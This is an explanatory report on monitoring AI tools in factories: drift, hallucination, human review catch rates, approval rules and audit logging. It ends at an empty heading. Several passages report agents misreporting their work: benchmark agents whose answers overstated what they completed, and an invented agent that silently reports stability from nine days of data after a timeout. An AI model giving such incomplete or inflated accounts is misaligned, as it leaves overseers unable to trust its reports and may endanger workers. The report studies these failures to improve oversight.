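# Monitoring AI tools in industrial engineering and production, and how well human review catches their errors

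## AI tools in factories and engineering offices, and how they fail after deployment

Monitoring an AI tool means measuring how it behaves once people rely on it. In factories and engineering offices, these tools inspect parts, forecast breakdowns, draft maintenance instructions, write control code and recommend machine settings. Most pass some kind of test before deployment, but some still fail later. How a tool fails depends a good deal on what it produces.

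A predictive model turns measurements into a label or a number. For example, a camera system above a conveyor labels each part good or defective, and another model uses vibration readings to estimate when a bearing will fail. In each case, someone could establish the correct answer without the tool, by measuring the part or taking the machine apart. Engineers call that answer the ground truth.

Language models produce text and code, and industrial firms now use them to draft documents such as maintenance procedures, inspection checklists, engineering summaries and incident reports (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, *Toward Epistemic Stability*, 2026). *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) covers a narrower use, in which a language model can suggest a repair after an equipment alert. Monitoring software in many facilities raises an alert when a sensor reading breaks a rule, but gives the technician little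 guidance on the repair.

Agents also take actions, such as querying a sensor database, running a forecast or opening a work order, and they choose the steps as they go. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents in a simulated workplace built from sensor data and work orders, most of it from the cooling equipment of a data centre. The best language model tested completed 65 per cent of the 141 tasks. An automated search of about 881 recorded runs found 122 cases in which the agent's answer overstated what it had completed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65 per cent is probably out of date. The overstated answers are a more lasting worry, because a reviewer who reads only the final message cannot see that anything is missing.

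### Where the tools sit in a plant

Engineers often sort a plant's equipment by the Purdue model, which runs from the sensors on the machines (level 0) up to the company's business networks (levels 4 and 5). The lower levels hold the operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, assigns AI uses to these levels roughly as follows.

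| Level | What sits there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that predictive models learn from |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one line or cell | Early warning of equipment trouble |
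| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and agents that work on documents and exported plant data |

Predictive models thus run mostly close to the machines, and language models mostly in the office. This separation protects the plant less than it seems to, because a technician may open a valve on the instruction of an assistant that has no access to the controls. An instruction carried on paper from the office network (level 4) to the equipment (level 0) bypasses every firewall between them.

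### Why tests before release are not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the tool has not changed. CISA explains that developers usually build some randomness into how the model picks its words. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeated questions. Those models are old, but Freeman and colleagues found the same problem with a newer one at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. Their production system interpreted trade abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) inconsistently from one session to the next, and often named the wrong component in its diagnosis as a result. Reducing the randomness makes answers more repeatable,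 but it does not correct a wrong association the model has learned, so that error recurs every time.

A test score can also mislead about long outputs. If a model gets each item in a list right with probability *p*, and the items fail independently, the chance that a list of *n* items contains no error is *p* to the power *n*. At 90 per cent accuracy per item, a ten-item list has about a 35 per cent chance of being error-free. Freeman and colleagues, who make this calculation, warn against taking it literally because one misread constraint early in a procedure tends to spoil everything that depends on it, so errors cluster. Even so, a model's accuracy on single answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on a ten-step procedure.

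The plant also changes after a tool is deployed. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) describes how new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns in a carpet mill change what counts as normal. According to *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025), a new product variant with a slightly different shape or coating can also change what counts as normal for a camera system.

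It is less clear how much accuracy defect detectors lose when imaging conditions change. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tests five detection methods, scoring each by how reliably it ranks a defective image above a sound one (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing). When the researchers added noise, blur and colour shifts to the images by computer, the best method fell from 91.6 to 74.4 and another fell from 90.7 to 48.6, no better than guessing. On a separate set of photographs taken under different lighting, backgrounds and camera angles, the losses ranged from 1.6 to 11.5 points. The simulated changes may therefore overstate the losses in a factory, though a drop of even a few points matters on a line that makes thousands of parts a day.

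Finally, the supplier may change the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers of language models rented over the internet update the weights, safety policies and serving machines while the address a plant uses stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports one such change in Microsoft's Azure service for gpt-4o between June and December 2025, visible in the probabilities the model assigned to words. Such a shift shows that something changed, but not whether the answers got worse. Behaviour can change substantially, though. Kirgis and colleagues (also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

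*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that nothing in an audit result shows that it has expired, so a plant's old test report looks the same even when it no longer holds. Engineers can check whether it still holds by rerunning the tool at regular intervals on a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs with known right answers.

### Hallucination, drift and misuse

A hallucination is content that the model's input, its sources or the real state of the plant do not support. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) examined the tasks that agents failed in AssetOpsBench and found invented equipment identifiers and fabricated sensor readings. They make the graph database they propose as a remedy, so their claim that it raises GPT-4's score from 65 to 82–83 per cent needs an independent check. Their description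 of the failures is easier to accept, since Patel and colleagues also report made-up parameters in the agents' tool calls. Such content is hard to spot at a desk because an invented pump number follows the plant's numbering scheme, and only someone who checks the asset register will notice that the pump does not exist.

Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer, that makes the outputs less accurate. In a factory that inspects magnetic tiles for surface defects, the example in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), sensors degrade, lighting changes with the seasons and material varies from batch to batch. What counts as a defect stays the same, but images of sound tiles no longer resemble the ones the model was trained on. This is data drift. In concept drift, the relationship between the input and the right answer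 changes. For example, a vibration level that was harmless before an overhaul may signal a failing pump after it. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists new process settings, ageing equipment and variable materials among the causes of drift, and adds that the change may be sudden, gradual or recurring.

Some writers also call a supplier's update drift, as *Auditing a Moving Target* does. It is more practical for a plant to distinguish drift from updates, because retraining on new data can correct drift in a model the plant runs itself, whereas after a supplier's update the plant needs to rerun its acceptance tests.

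Misuse happens when people use a tool for a purpose it was never approved or tested for. Suppose a shift leader pastes a list of alarms into an assistant meant for drafting maintenance instructions and asks whether the line can keep running with a guard switch bypassed. The assistant will answer fluently and may be right. The question is still misuse, because tests of the assistant's drafting would not have covered it and because, in CISA's view, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

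### From log to correction

Catching these failures takes a sequence of steps, and the order matters:

1. **Log.** The plant records what went into the tool, what came out and which version of the model produced it.
2. **Automated check.** Software tests the output before a person sees it, for instance by looking up every equipment number in the asset register.
3. **Validation gate.** Nobody can use the output until a person has accepted, corrected or rejected it.
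4. **Use.** A technician carries out the instruction, or the line scraps the part.
5. **Outcome.** The plant learns what happened: the repaired pump runs, or it leaks.
6. **Correction.** Someone repairs the error and whatever let it through. If the tool has lost the plant's trust, work returns to the fallback, the way of doing the job without AI.

Most plans for using AI tools safely rely heavily on people to validate the output before it is used. But people tend to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

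An AI tool's output can be hard to check against outcomes. When a model forecasts that a bearing will fail and the crew replaces it in time and scraps the old one, nobody learns whether the forecast was right unless someone cuts the old bearing open. A rejected draft usually has no outcome to check.

### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well a check works. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 drafts, of which 10 are wrong. She marks as wrong 7 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 correct drafts.

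- The **base rate of errors** is the share of wrong outputs among all that reach the check, here 10 per cent.
- Her **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs that she identifies, 7 out of 10 or 70 per cent.
- Her **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly marks, 9 out of 90 or 10 per cent.
- The 3 wrong drafts that she passes become **escaped errors** once someone uses them, provided no later check stops them.

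The base rate of errors that a reviewer faces depends on any filtering before the review as well as on the tool. If software first removes half of the wrong drafts, the reviewer faces a lower base rate than the tool produced.

Another hypothetical plant, larger than the first, uses an assistant that drafts 1,000 maintenance instructions a month. Fifty of them contain a serious error, one that could injure someone, damage equipment or spoil the job if a technician followed it, such as a wrong torque or a missing step to cut the power. This base rate of 5 per cent assumes a rather good assistant. If each instruction had ten steps and the steps failed independently, the assistant would have to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

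Consider a plant where a person is the only check on 1,000 instructions a month, 50 of them faulty. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors lets 20 faulty instructions through to the workshop each month, and one who catches 90 per cent lets 5 through. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent wrongly stops 95 of the 950 good instructions, nearly twice the number of faulty ones. If the plant judges reviewers by how often they are right, someone who approves everything unread will score 95 per cent while catching none of the 50 errors.

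### What practitioners report

The invented plant has 50 errors, but people at a real plant don't know how many they have. They can learn something about their reviewers by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real drafts. Measuring the true base rate requires ground truth, and the lack of it is one of the main complaints of people who monitor AI professionally.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, collects these complaints for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. The resulting scheme has six kinds of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human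 factors (how people and the system work together), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on society. For the plant with the 1,000 instructions, the 50 errors fall under functionality and the reviewer's catch rate under human factors.

Several of the barriers correspond closely to the steps from log to correction. Ground truth for a system in use is often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered across many machines and services, so reconstructing one output means piecing together records from several of them. Participants also pointed to the cost of keeping a human in the loop, and according to one of the reviewed papers, people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale. In the invented plant, reading all 1,000 instructions at six minutes each would take 100 hours a month. Some participants did not know which tools their colleagues were using, because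 staff ask some of their questions through personal accounts, which no log or gate covers.

NIST AI 800-4 collects practitioners' views and tests no methods. It can support the claim that people in the field run into these barriers, but not an estimate of how often, or a judgement on which remedy works. Factories were not its particular subject either; the focus lies on generative AI in general, and 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, against some 42 who deploy or distribute systems. (The headcounts are a little loose: the total of "over 250 participants" does not match the three workshops' own figures, which add up to 216.)

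Human factors, which bear directly on human review, made up a larger share of the workshop participants' comments than of the papers' content. They also had the longest list of unsolved problems. Rao and colleagues cautiously suggest that research has neglected the subject.

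## Deciding which outputs a person must approve

A plant that cannot spare 100 hours a month to read every draft has to decide which drafts to read. The decision can differ between two outputs of the same tool, so an assistant that writes both shutdown procedures and lubrication rounds needs a separate rule for each.

### Four questions about each kind of output

The plant should grade each output by how much harm the recommended action could do if it were wrong, not by the diagnosis behind it, because the harm comes from what someone does on the tool's advice. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industry, separates the two. An assistant may correctly diagnose a worn seal and then recommend opening the pump before draining the line. A tool can also raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and it is easy to grade only one of these errors.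 In a fictional example by CISA, a tool forecasts generator failures, and the only risk listed is that the plant replaces equipment too early. A failure that the tool doesn't forecast would probably cost more.

One consideration in deciding which outputs need approval is whether an error can be undone. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in computer network operations, the person who approves a change should see the exact change, the checks already done, a plan for trying it on a small part of the network first, and the steps for reversing it. A plant could require the same of its AI tools. If nobody can provide the steps for reversing an action, the plant should treat the action as irreversible.

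Whether a person must approve an output depends partly on whether a later step would reveal an error before it does harm. A wrong part number comes to light when the storeroom cannot find the part, but an overtightened bolt may hold for a year before it fails.

Finally, the decision depends on how much time a reviewer has. The generator forecast in CISA's example arrives 30 days ahead, which leaves weeks for a second opinion. But if a controller adjusts a valve ten times a second, a person can't approve each adjustment.

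The answers lead to a rule for each kind of output. Where two rules fit, the stricter one applies.

1. If the process cannot wait for a person, contain errors with hard limits and interlocks. If these cannot contain the worst error, the tool should not control the process.
2. If an error could injure someone or wreck equipment, and nobody could undo it or notice it in time, a person approves every output.
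3. If an error would be costly but not dangerous, and software can recognise most errors of that kind, a person approves the outputs that the software flags.
4. If a later step would reveal the error cheaply and someone could still put it right, the plant reviews a sample or audits the outputs after use.

### What each arrangement costs and lets through

In the plant with 1,000 maintenance drafts a month, 50 are faulty and each draft takes six minutes to read. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the faulty drafts she reads, and the flagging software marks 40 faulty drafts and 95 good ones.

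| Arrangement | Drafts read before use | Reading time before use | Faulty drafts that reach the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | 1,000 | 100 hours | 5 |
| Approval of flagged outputs | 135 | 13.5 hours | 14 |
| Review of a random sample of 100 | 100 | 10 hours | 45 or 46 |
| Audit after use | 0 | 0 hours | 50 |

The 90 per cent catch rate is an assumption and probably too high, and a reviewer's real rate may well differ from row to row.

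Requiring approval of every output is the only arrangement in which a person has a chance to catch every error before it does harm. It also takes the most time and delays good drafts along with bad ones. Reviewers still miss errors that look right, and the design of the approval screen can lead them to miss more. *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026) describes software that searches factory data for patterns and lets a reviewer approve, reject or defer each finding. The reviewer must write notes to reject a finding but apparently not to approve one, which would give a tired reviewer a small reason to approve findings she doubts.

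When people see only flagged outputs, the share of errors they stop is the software's catch rate multiplied by their own. Here the software flags 80 per cent of errors and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those, so together they stop 72 per cent. Ten of the 14 escaped errors in the table never reached the reviewer, so reading more carefully would not have helped her catch them. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant that works this way. Software compares each answer and the records it cites with a store of facts about the equipment. Failed and low-confidence answers go to a person, and the rest can go straight into the maintenance system, for example as a work order. An answer that cites a real record but draws the wrong conclusion from it might well pass.

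Reviewing a sample of drafts stops few errors, because most faulty drafts are not in the sample. It helps show how many errors the tool makes and whether the number is rising, but the sample can be too small even for that. If one draft in 100 has a particular fault, a random sample of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

An audit after use requires no reading beforehand, but it lets every error through at least once. It can stop the same error from recurring if the first one left evidence. Auditing after use is acceptable for a summary of the night shift's log, which someone can correct the next morning, but not for a procedure that specifies which valve a technician should close.

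### Control loops that no person can keep up with

A control loop repeatedly measures a process, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the equipment. At ten adjustments a second, it produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If a person had to approve each one, either the process would stall or the person would approve outputs without checking them.

In such a loop, people can approve the boundaries once and let equipment enforce them. A hard limit is a maximum or minimum value that the controller stays within, whatever the AI tool outputs. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, it can stop a press from closing while its guard is open. Both have to run on controllers that the tool cannot alter. Where possible, they should also use sensors separate from the tool's, since one faulty sensor could otherwise give both the tool and the protection a wrong reading.

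Limits stop dangerous errors but let less serious ones through. Suppose a furnace may run between 840 and 860 °C and today's batch needs 845 °C. A tool that holds the furnace at 858 °C stays within the limits but may still spoil the steel. Narrower limits would catch more of these errors but leave the tool less room to make improvements. The plant has to find the remaining errors by testing samples of the product.

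Giving the tool a slower job can often avoid the problem. If it recommends a new target temperature once an hour and a conventional controller makes the fast adjustments, an operator has time to consider each recommendation.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its eight partner agencies make a similar distinction in their guidance on AI in operational technology. They call a tool passive if it only gives advice, which operators can put through the plant's existing change management process for reviewing, approving and recording equipment changes. Active tools influence the controls directly, and the agencies urge caution with them because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial equipment.

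For a tool that updates control logic, the agencies recommend intervention points in the process, where a person can step in. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the process state can trigger the intervention. For example, a tool might adjust a pump freely until a second pressure gauge gives a different reading from the first, and then wait for an operator.

Whether a tool is passive or active is a good indication of how much time a reviewer has, but only a weak one of how much harm an error could do, since bad advice from a passive maintenance assistant can still injure a technician. Existing change management may also be unable to handle the number of proposals. A committee used to reviewing twenty a month cannot give the same attention to 1,000.

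The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the tool's outputs fall below the required performance or safety. They give no figures, which would depend on the process. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. A threshold is of little use if nobody can still run the plant without AI, so staff need to practice doing so.

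They prefer network designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the system has no standing access back in. The aim is security, but the design also protects the validation gate, because a tool that cannot write to a controller has no way to carry out its own advice before a person approves it.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and binding duties have to come from law and regulators. The agencies list error detection as a benefit of human oversight but cite no measured catch rates. A plant can use the guidance to decide where to put people, but it will need other evidence to judge how many errors they will stop.

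### A defect camera

A camera inspects 3,600 parts an hour, of which 2 per cent are defective. Suppose it misses one defect in ten and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the sound parts. It would then reject about 100 parts an hour, 35 of them sound, and pass 7 defective ones.

No inspector can approve a part every second, but one can review the rejected parts later if the line drops them into a bin instead of scrapping them. At 20 seconds each, the inspector can check an hour's rejects in about 33 minutes and return the sound ones. This approval of flagged outputs catches only the wrong rejections.

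The 7 missed defects are among about 3,500 passed parts. An inspector who measures 50 of those parts an hour will come across a missed defect about once every ten hours. That may be enough for scratches on a cover, since the customer can return the part. It clearly isn't enough for cracks in a brake component, which could kill someone and which later steps may not reveal. The plant then needs a second test for every part, using a method that doesn't depend on the camera, such as ultrasound, and at this speed a machine has to do it.

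### A maintenance-instruction assistant

An error here can be fatal, for example if the draft omits the step that cuts the power, and the technician may not notice the omission in time. For planned work, a reviewer has hours or days to check the draft. The procedure therefore calls for a person to approve every output, at least for jobs that involve electricity, pressure, lifting or the removal of guards.

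If 300 of the 1,000 monthly drafts concern such jobs, reading them takes 30 hours at six minutes each. The plant could instead use its 100 hours to review only those 300, at 20 minutes each. Checking a sample might be enough for the other 700, which are mostly for cleaning and lubrication. The plant should sort the drafts using its own list of equipment and hazards rather than rely on the assistant, because an assistant that missed a hazard when drafting is likely to miss it when sorting.

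This arrangement is harder to follow during night-time breakdowns, when there are only minutes for review and the person on shift may not have the authority to approve a procedure. The safer rule is to use an existing approved procedure without the assistant.

### A tool that proposes machining corrections

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that proposes corrections for milling titanium rotor blades. The team cut 16 blades and scanned each at 30 points to see where its shape differed from the design. MAKA attributes part of the difference to the machine's imperfect path and part to a trend from one blade to the next, which suggests tool wear. It attributes the remaining systematic difference mainly to bending and other effects the model does not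 capture.

It then converts the desired correction into offsets, which are small changes to the tool length and radius that the machine uses. The tool is tilted by 25 degrees, so a correction Δ becomes a length offset of Δ cos 25° and a radius offset of Δ sin 25°. For example, a correction of 0.004 inches gives offsets of about 0.0036 and 0.0017 inches. A correction with the wrong sign would double the error instead of removing it.

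A bad offset can ruin an expensive blade by cutting away metal that can't be put back, though a scan afterwards would reveal the wrong shape. A person has time to check each correction, because machining takes minutes to hours and MAKA needs only 4.3 seconds. A person should therefore approve each correction, and the shop should cut and scan one blade before applying the correction to the rest.

MAKA includes an approval step. A language model called the critic first checks whether a proposal answers the question, whether every number comes from a calculation tool, whether every machining rule has a source, and whether the offsets have the right sign and stay within bounds. The critic accepts the proposal, sends it back for revision, or escalates it to a person along with the failed checks. It must escalate after a set number of failed attempts. Accepted proposals go to the user, who reviews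 them before they enter the software that generates the tool path.

The bounds come from shop-floor limits and from a knowledge base that another language model extracted from four technical papers. Hoang and colleagues don't give the bounds' numerical values. Three of the four papers deal mainly with lathe work or turn-milling, so their limits may not apply well to a milled blade. The bounds are also weaker than an interlock because a person can override the critic, and MAKA only records the override.

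The tests covered only the software, not the people who approve its outputs. On 75 questions about blade data, six small open models did better inside MAKA than alone with the same tools, by as much as 87.5 percentage points on questions that needed several calculations. (Each level of difficulty had 25 questions, so one question is worth 4 points, and 87.5 is an odd figure unless the team averaged several runs or left some questions out.) When the researchers removed some of the hints about which calculations a question required, a score that combines missing and unnecessary calculations, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.29 without the critic to 0.67 with it. On multiple-choice questions about titanium machining, access to the knowledge base raised accuracy from 47 to 57 per cent, which still leaves many errors for the approver to catch.

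Hoang and colleagues simulated the corrections but did not cut a corrected blade. In the simulation, the corrections reduced the predicted deviation from about 0.01 inch to about 0.001 inch over most of the surface. They describe this as a check before deployment. They do not report testing whether the critic stops an offset that is too large, which is the error the bounds are meant to prevent, or whether an engineer would notice one.

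One of their printed examples contains a mismatch that an engineer would have to notice. The user asks for corrections for parts 4 to 16, meaning blades. The answer describes its values as belonging to "inspection pairs 4–16", which are places on a blade, and the list below it starts at pair 2. This may be only loose wording, but an approver would still have to find out which blades the numbers came from before using them.

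### What published systems ask of people

MAKA's approval step is more explicit than most. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, 2026) reviews 180 studies selected from 1,086 database records, 76 of which apply language models or other generative AI in manufacturing. In those studies, operators typically act as "prompt-givers or passive supervisors". The literature seldom defines how a person's judgement enters the decision or how the system uses the person's feedback. A phrase such as "a human reviews the output" can therefore describe an engineer who recalculates an offset or an operator who is merely present.

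Tests are even rarer. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues found no standard criteria for assessing how well people and these systems work together, and the studies are hard to compare because they use different methods and data. Only eight of the applications concern repair and maintenance, and few of those are validated field studies. The search excluded conference papers, where much computing research is published, so it may have missed some tests, but probably too few to change these conclusions.

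The reviewers propose that high-risk recommendations always go through a simulation or an isolated trial before anyone carries them out, and that low-risk ones get lighter checks. A person would also have to approve decisions that may affect workers' safety. This agrees with grading outputs by the harm they could do, but the reviewers present it as a way to organise research and have not tested it. They also warn that review can tire operators, and that inexperienced operators in particular may accept bad recommendations because they lack the expertise to question them. For the maintenance assistant, that is a reason to make someone who has done the job by hand responsible for approval.

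## Logging what the tool received, what it produced and what people did with it

Even an approver who knows how to do the job by hand will miss some errors, and the plant may discover an error only when a machine fails months later. By then nobody remembers the draft, the supplier may have changed the model, and the document office may have replaced the manual. Finding the cause therefore depends on what the plant logged at the time.

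### What one record holds

A good record lets an engineer who wasn't there work out which step introduced an error. For a maintenance assistant, it should include the time, the equipment, the user and the exact request. These assistants usually search the plant's documents first and pass the best matches to the model, so the record should also include those documents and their revision numbers. It should give the versions of the model and the prompt (the plant's standing instructions to the model), along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. If the assistant queried other software, the record should include each query and its result. It should also contain the output, the results of the automated checks, the reviewer's decision, edits and time taken, and, once known, what happened to the equipment.

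The following invented record concerns a pump whose maker changed to a weaker grade of flange bolt. The maker therefore lowered the tightening torque from 300 newton metres (N·m) in revision C of the manual to 210 N·m in revision D.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 0417 |
| Time | 9 February 2026, 14:06 |
| Asset | Cooling-water pump P-204 |
| User | Planner U-31 |
| Request | "Draft the procedure for replacing the discharge flange gasket on P-204." |
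| Retrieved documents | Pump manual PM-88, revision C, page 41; isolation procedure IS-12, revision 6, page 2 |
| Date of document index | 3 October 2025 |
| Model | Requested: M-large. Answered: M-large-2026-01 |
| Prompt version | Maintenance drafting, version 14 |
| Settings | Temperature 0 |
| Tool calls | Asset register, query "P-204". Result: in service, manual PM-88 |
| Output | 1. Stop P-204 and lock out the motor. 2. Close valves V-17 and V-18. 3. Drain the casing. 4. Remove the eight M16 flange bolts and the old gasket. 5. Fit the new gasket and new bolts. 6. Tighten the bolts crosswise to 300 N·m. 7. Open the valves, remove the lock and check for leaks. |
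| Automated checks | Equipment numbers exist in the register: pass. Torque agrees with the retrieved page: pass |
| Reviewer's decision | R-07 approved with one edit, 14:31 |
| Edits | Step 3, added: "and check that gauge PG-9 reads zero" |
| Review time | 2 minutes 10 seconds; R-07 opened page 41 from the link |
| Outcome | 11 February: crew completed work order 55812. 14 September: two bolts broken, flange leaking |

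In September, an engineer uses the work order to find the record. Step 6 gives 300 N·m, but the current manual gives 210. The record lists revision C as the source, and page 41 of revision C does give 300, so the model copied its source correctly. The document office had issued revision D in November, but the index, the searchable copy of the plant's documents, dated from October, so a better model would have made the same mistake.

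The record also shows why nobody caught the error. The automated check and the reviewer, who opened the link, both compared the draft only with the page it came from. She would have caught the error by checking the revision number against the document register, but not by reading more carefully. The engineer can now search the log for every other draft since November that was based on revision C and send crews to replace those bolts before they break.

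If the log had recorded only "pump manual PM-88", the engineer would have opened the current revision, found 210 and reasonably concluded that the model had invented the 300. The plant might then have changed its model and left the old index in place.

### Traces for agents

An agent's log needs a separate entry for each step. A trace is the record of one complete run, and a span is the entry for one step, such as a database query. Each span records when the step started and ended, and which step triggered it.

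Suppose a planner asks an agent whether a pump can run until the planned stop in three weeks.

1. The agent looks up the pump's vibration sensor.
2. It requests 90 days of readings, and the database times out.
3. It tries again with a shorter period and receives 9 days.
4. It runs a forecast on these readings and finds no upward trend.
5. It answers that vibration is stable and the pump can run until the stop.

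Nine days of data may be too few to reveal a slow rise, but the answer doesn't mention how short the period was. If the plant logs only the answer, it will look sensible to an investigator. If the pump survives until the stop, the method will seem to have worked, even though it will fail on another pump. Patel and colleagues were able to find overstated answers in AssetOpsBench because they had the recorded runs. Agents can also hallucinate a value in an intermediate step, and software can check for that only if the trace includes the step.

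How much a trace contains depends on its settings. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for the data programs emit about their own operation. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool call includes the error type if the call failed, but the query and its result are optional. With those options off, the pump trace would show one timeout and one successful query, but not that the second query covered only nine days.

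A trace also covers only software that someone has set up to emit it. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway (a server through which a company routes its calls to language models) records the calls that pass through it but misses whatever the agent does locally. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, so the admission is credible. He adds that traces do not expose a model's private reasoning. An engineer can see that the agent shortened the period but may have to guess why.

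### The state of the standards

OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI are still in development, so their names and definitions can change. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang it had made no official release from there by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the changes by version, including the renaming of the field for the supplier's name from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. A search for the new name would miss every older record, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

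The defaults matter more to a plant than the names. In the edition before the move, OpenTelemetry recommends that software not record instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone turns this on, because they are large and often sensitive. Recording retrieved documents is also optional. With these defaults, record 0417 would keep the time, the model and perhaps the temperature, but lose the request, the manual and the torque. Even when retrieved documents are recorded, the format specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each, so a plant has to add the revision itself, for instance by using "PM-88-C" as the identifier.

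ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage. A draft European companion, CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN 18229-1*, had gone out for comment a week earlier. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its entry for the German adoption of the ISO/IEC text, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, so publication was probably close.

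The draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN/CLC/JTC 21, 2025) describes a log entry as a combination of parts such as a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a severity. A person overriding the system counts as a type of event. Where risk management requires it and the technology allows it, people must be able to trace connections between entries. The documentation must cover what the system does when the log's memory is full, such as overwriting old entries.

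Under the draft, each organisation chooses which events to log based on its own assessment of risk. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, lists the information that logs must hold under the draft, and most of it concerns software errors: error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps. The wrong torque caused no software error, so a plant that logged only what is on VDE's list could still be unable to explain the broken bolts.

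### How much to keep, and who may see it

Text takes up little space, so the plant can store every record in full. If each of the 1,000 monthly drafts takes up 100 kilobytes with its sources, that comes to 100 megabytes a month. Keeping a random one in ten would save very little space and have a 90 per cent chance of losing record 0417. The plant couldn't pick out the important records instead, because nobody knows in February which bolts will break in September. When a busy agent produces too many spans to keep, OpenTelemetry recommends that any software that saves the texts separately should run for every span, including those that sampling drops.

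At 2 megabytes an image, the camera that inspects 3,600 parts an hour produces about 7 gigabytes of images an hour. The plant could keep the result for every part but store images of only the 100 or so rejects and the 50 passed parts that the inspector measures, which would take 0.3 gigabytes an hour. If a customer then returned a defective part that the camera had passed, there would be about a 1.4 per cent chance that the plant still had its image. For a brake component, that is a good reason to pay to store every image.

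How long to keep records depends on how late an error can surface. The bolts broke seven months after the job, so a plant that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no record to check. One workable rule for equipment is to keep the record until the next overhaul, when someone opens the machine anyway. VDE's summary, however, advises long-term storage only for logs that legal or regulatory purposes require. A plant can reconcile the two by keeping the technical fields for years and removing the names much earlier, unless the law requires it to keep them.

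A log is also evidence, and some people may have reason to change it after an accident. To make changes visible, software can calculate a hash for each record, a short code that comes out differently if a single character changes. If *r* is the text of a record and *H* the function that calculates the code, the hash of record *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Because each hash depends on the one before, changing record 0417 would invalidate its hash and all later ones. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the plant should send the latest hash every day to someone outside the administrator's control. New facts, such as the broken bolts, go in as entries linked to the record, which leaves the original unchanged. These measures don't help if the original entry was false or if nobody made one.

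Prompts and retrieved pages can contain recipes, tolerances and drawings. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised plant data to plan more targeted damage, and a complete AI log centralises such data. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text separately under its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An outside monitoring service would then receive times and error types but not process data such as torque values. OpenTelemetry had not yet documented a common format for these references, so a plant that changes its monitoring service may have to rebuild the links.

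The log also shows, minute by minute, how each reviewer works. Replacing names with codes such as R-07 gives reviewers some privacy if the line manager doesn't hold the key, but if only one reviewer works the night shift, the time of an entry identifies her. Managers also have a practical reason not to judge reviewers by their review times. Reviewers who know they are judged this way can leave a draft open while they do something else, and the times then no longer measure how long they spent reviewing.

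### Common gaps in logs

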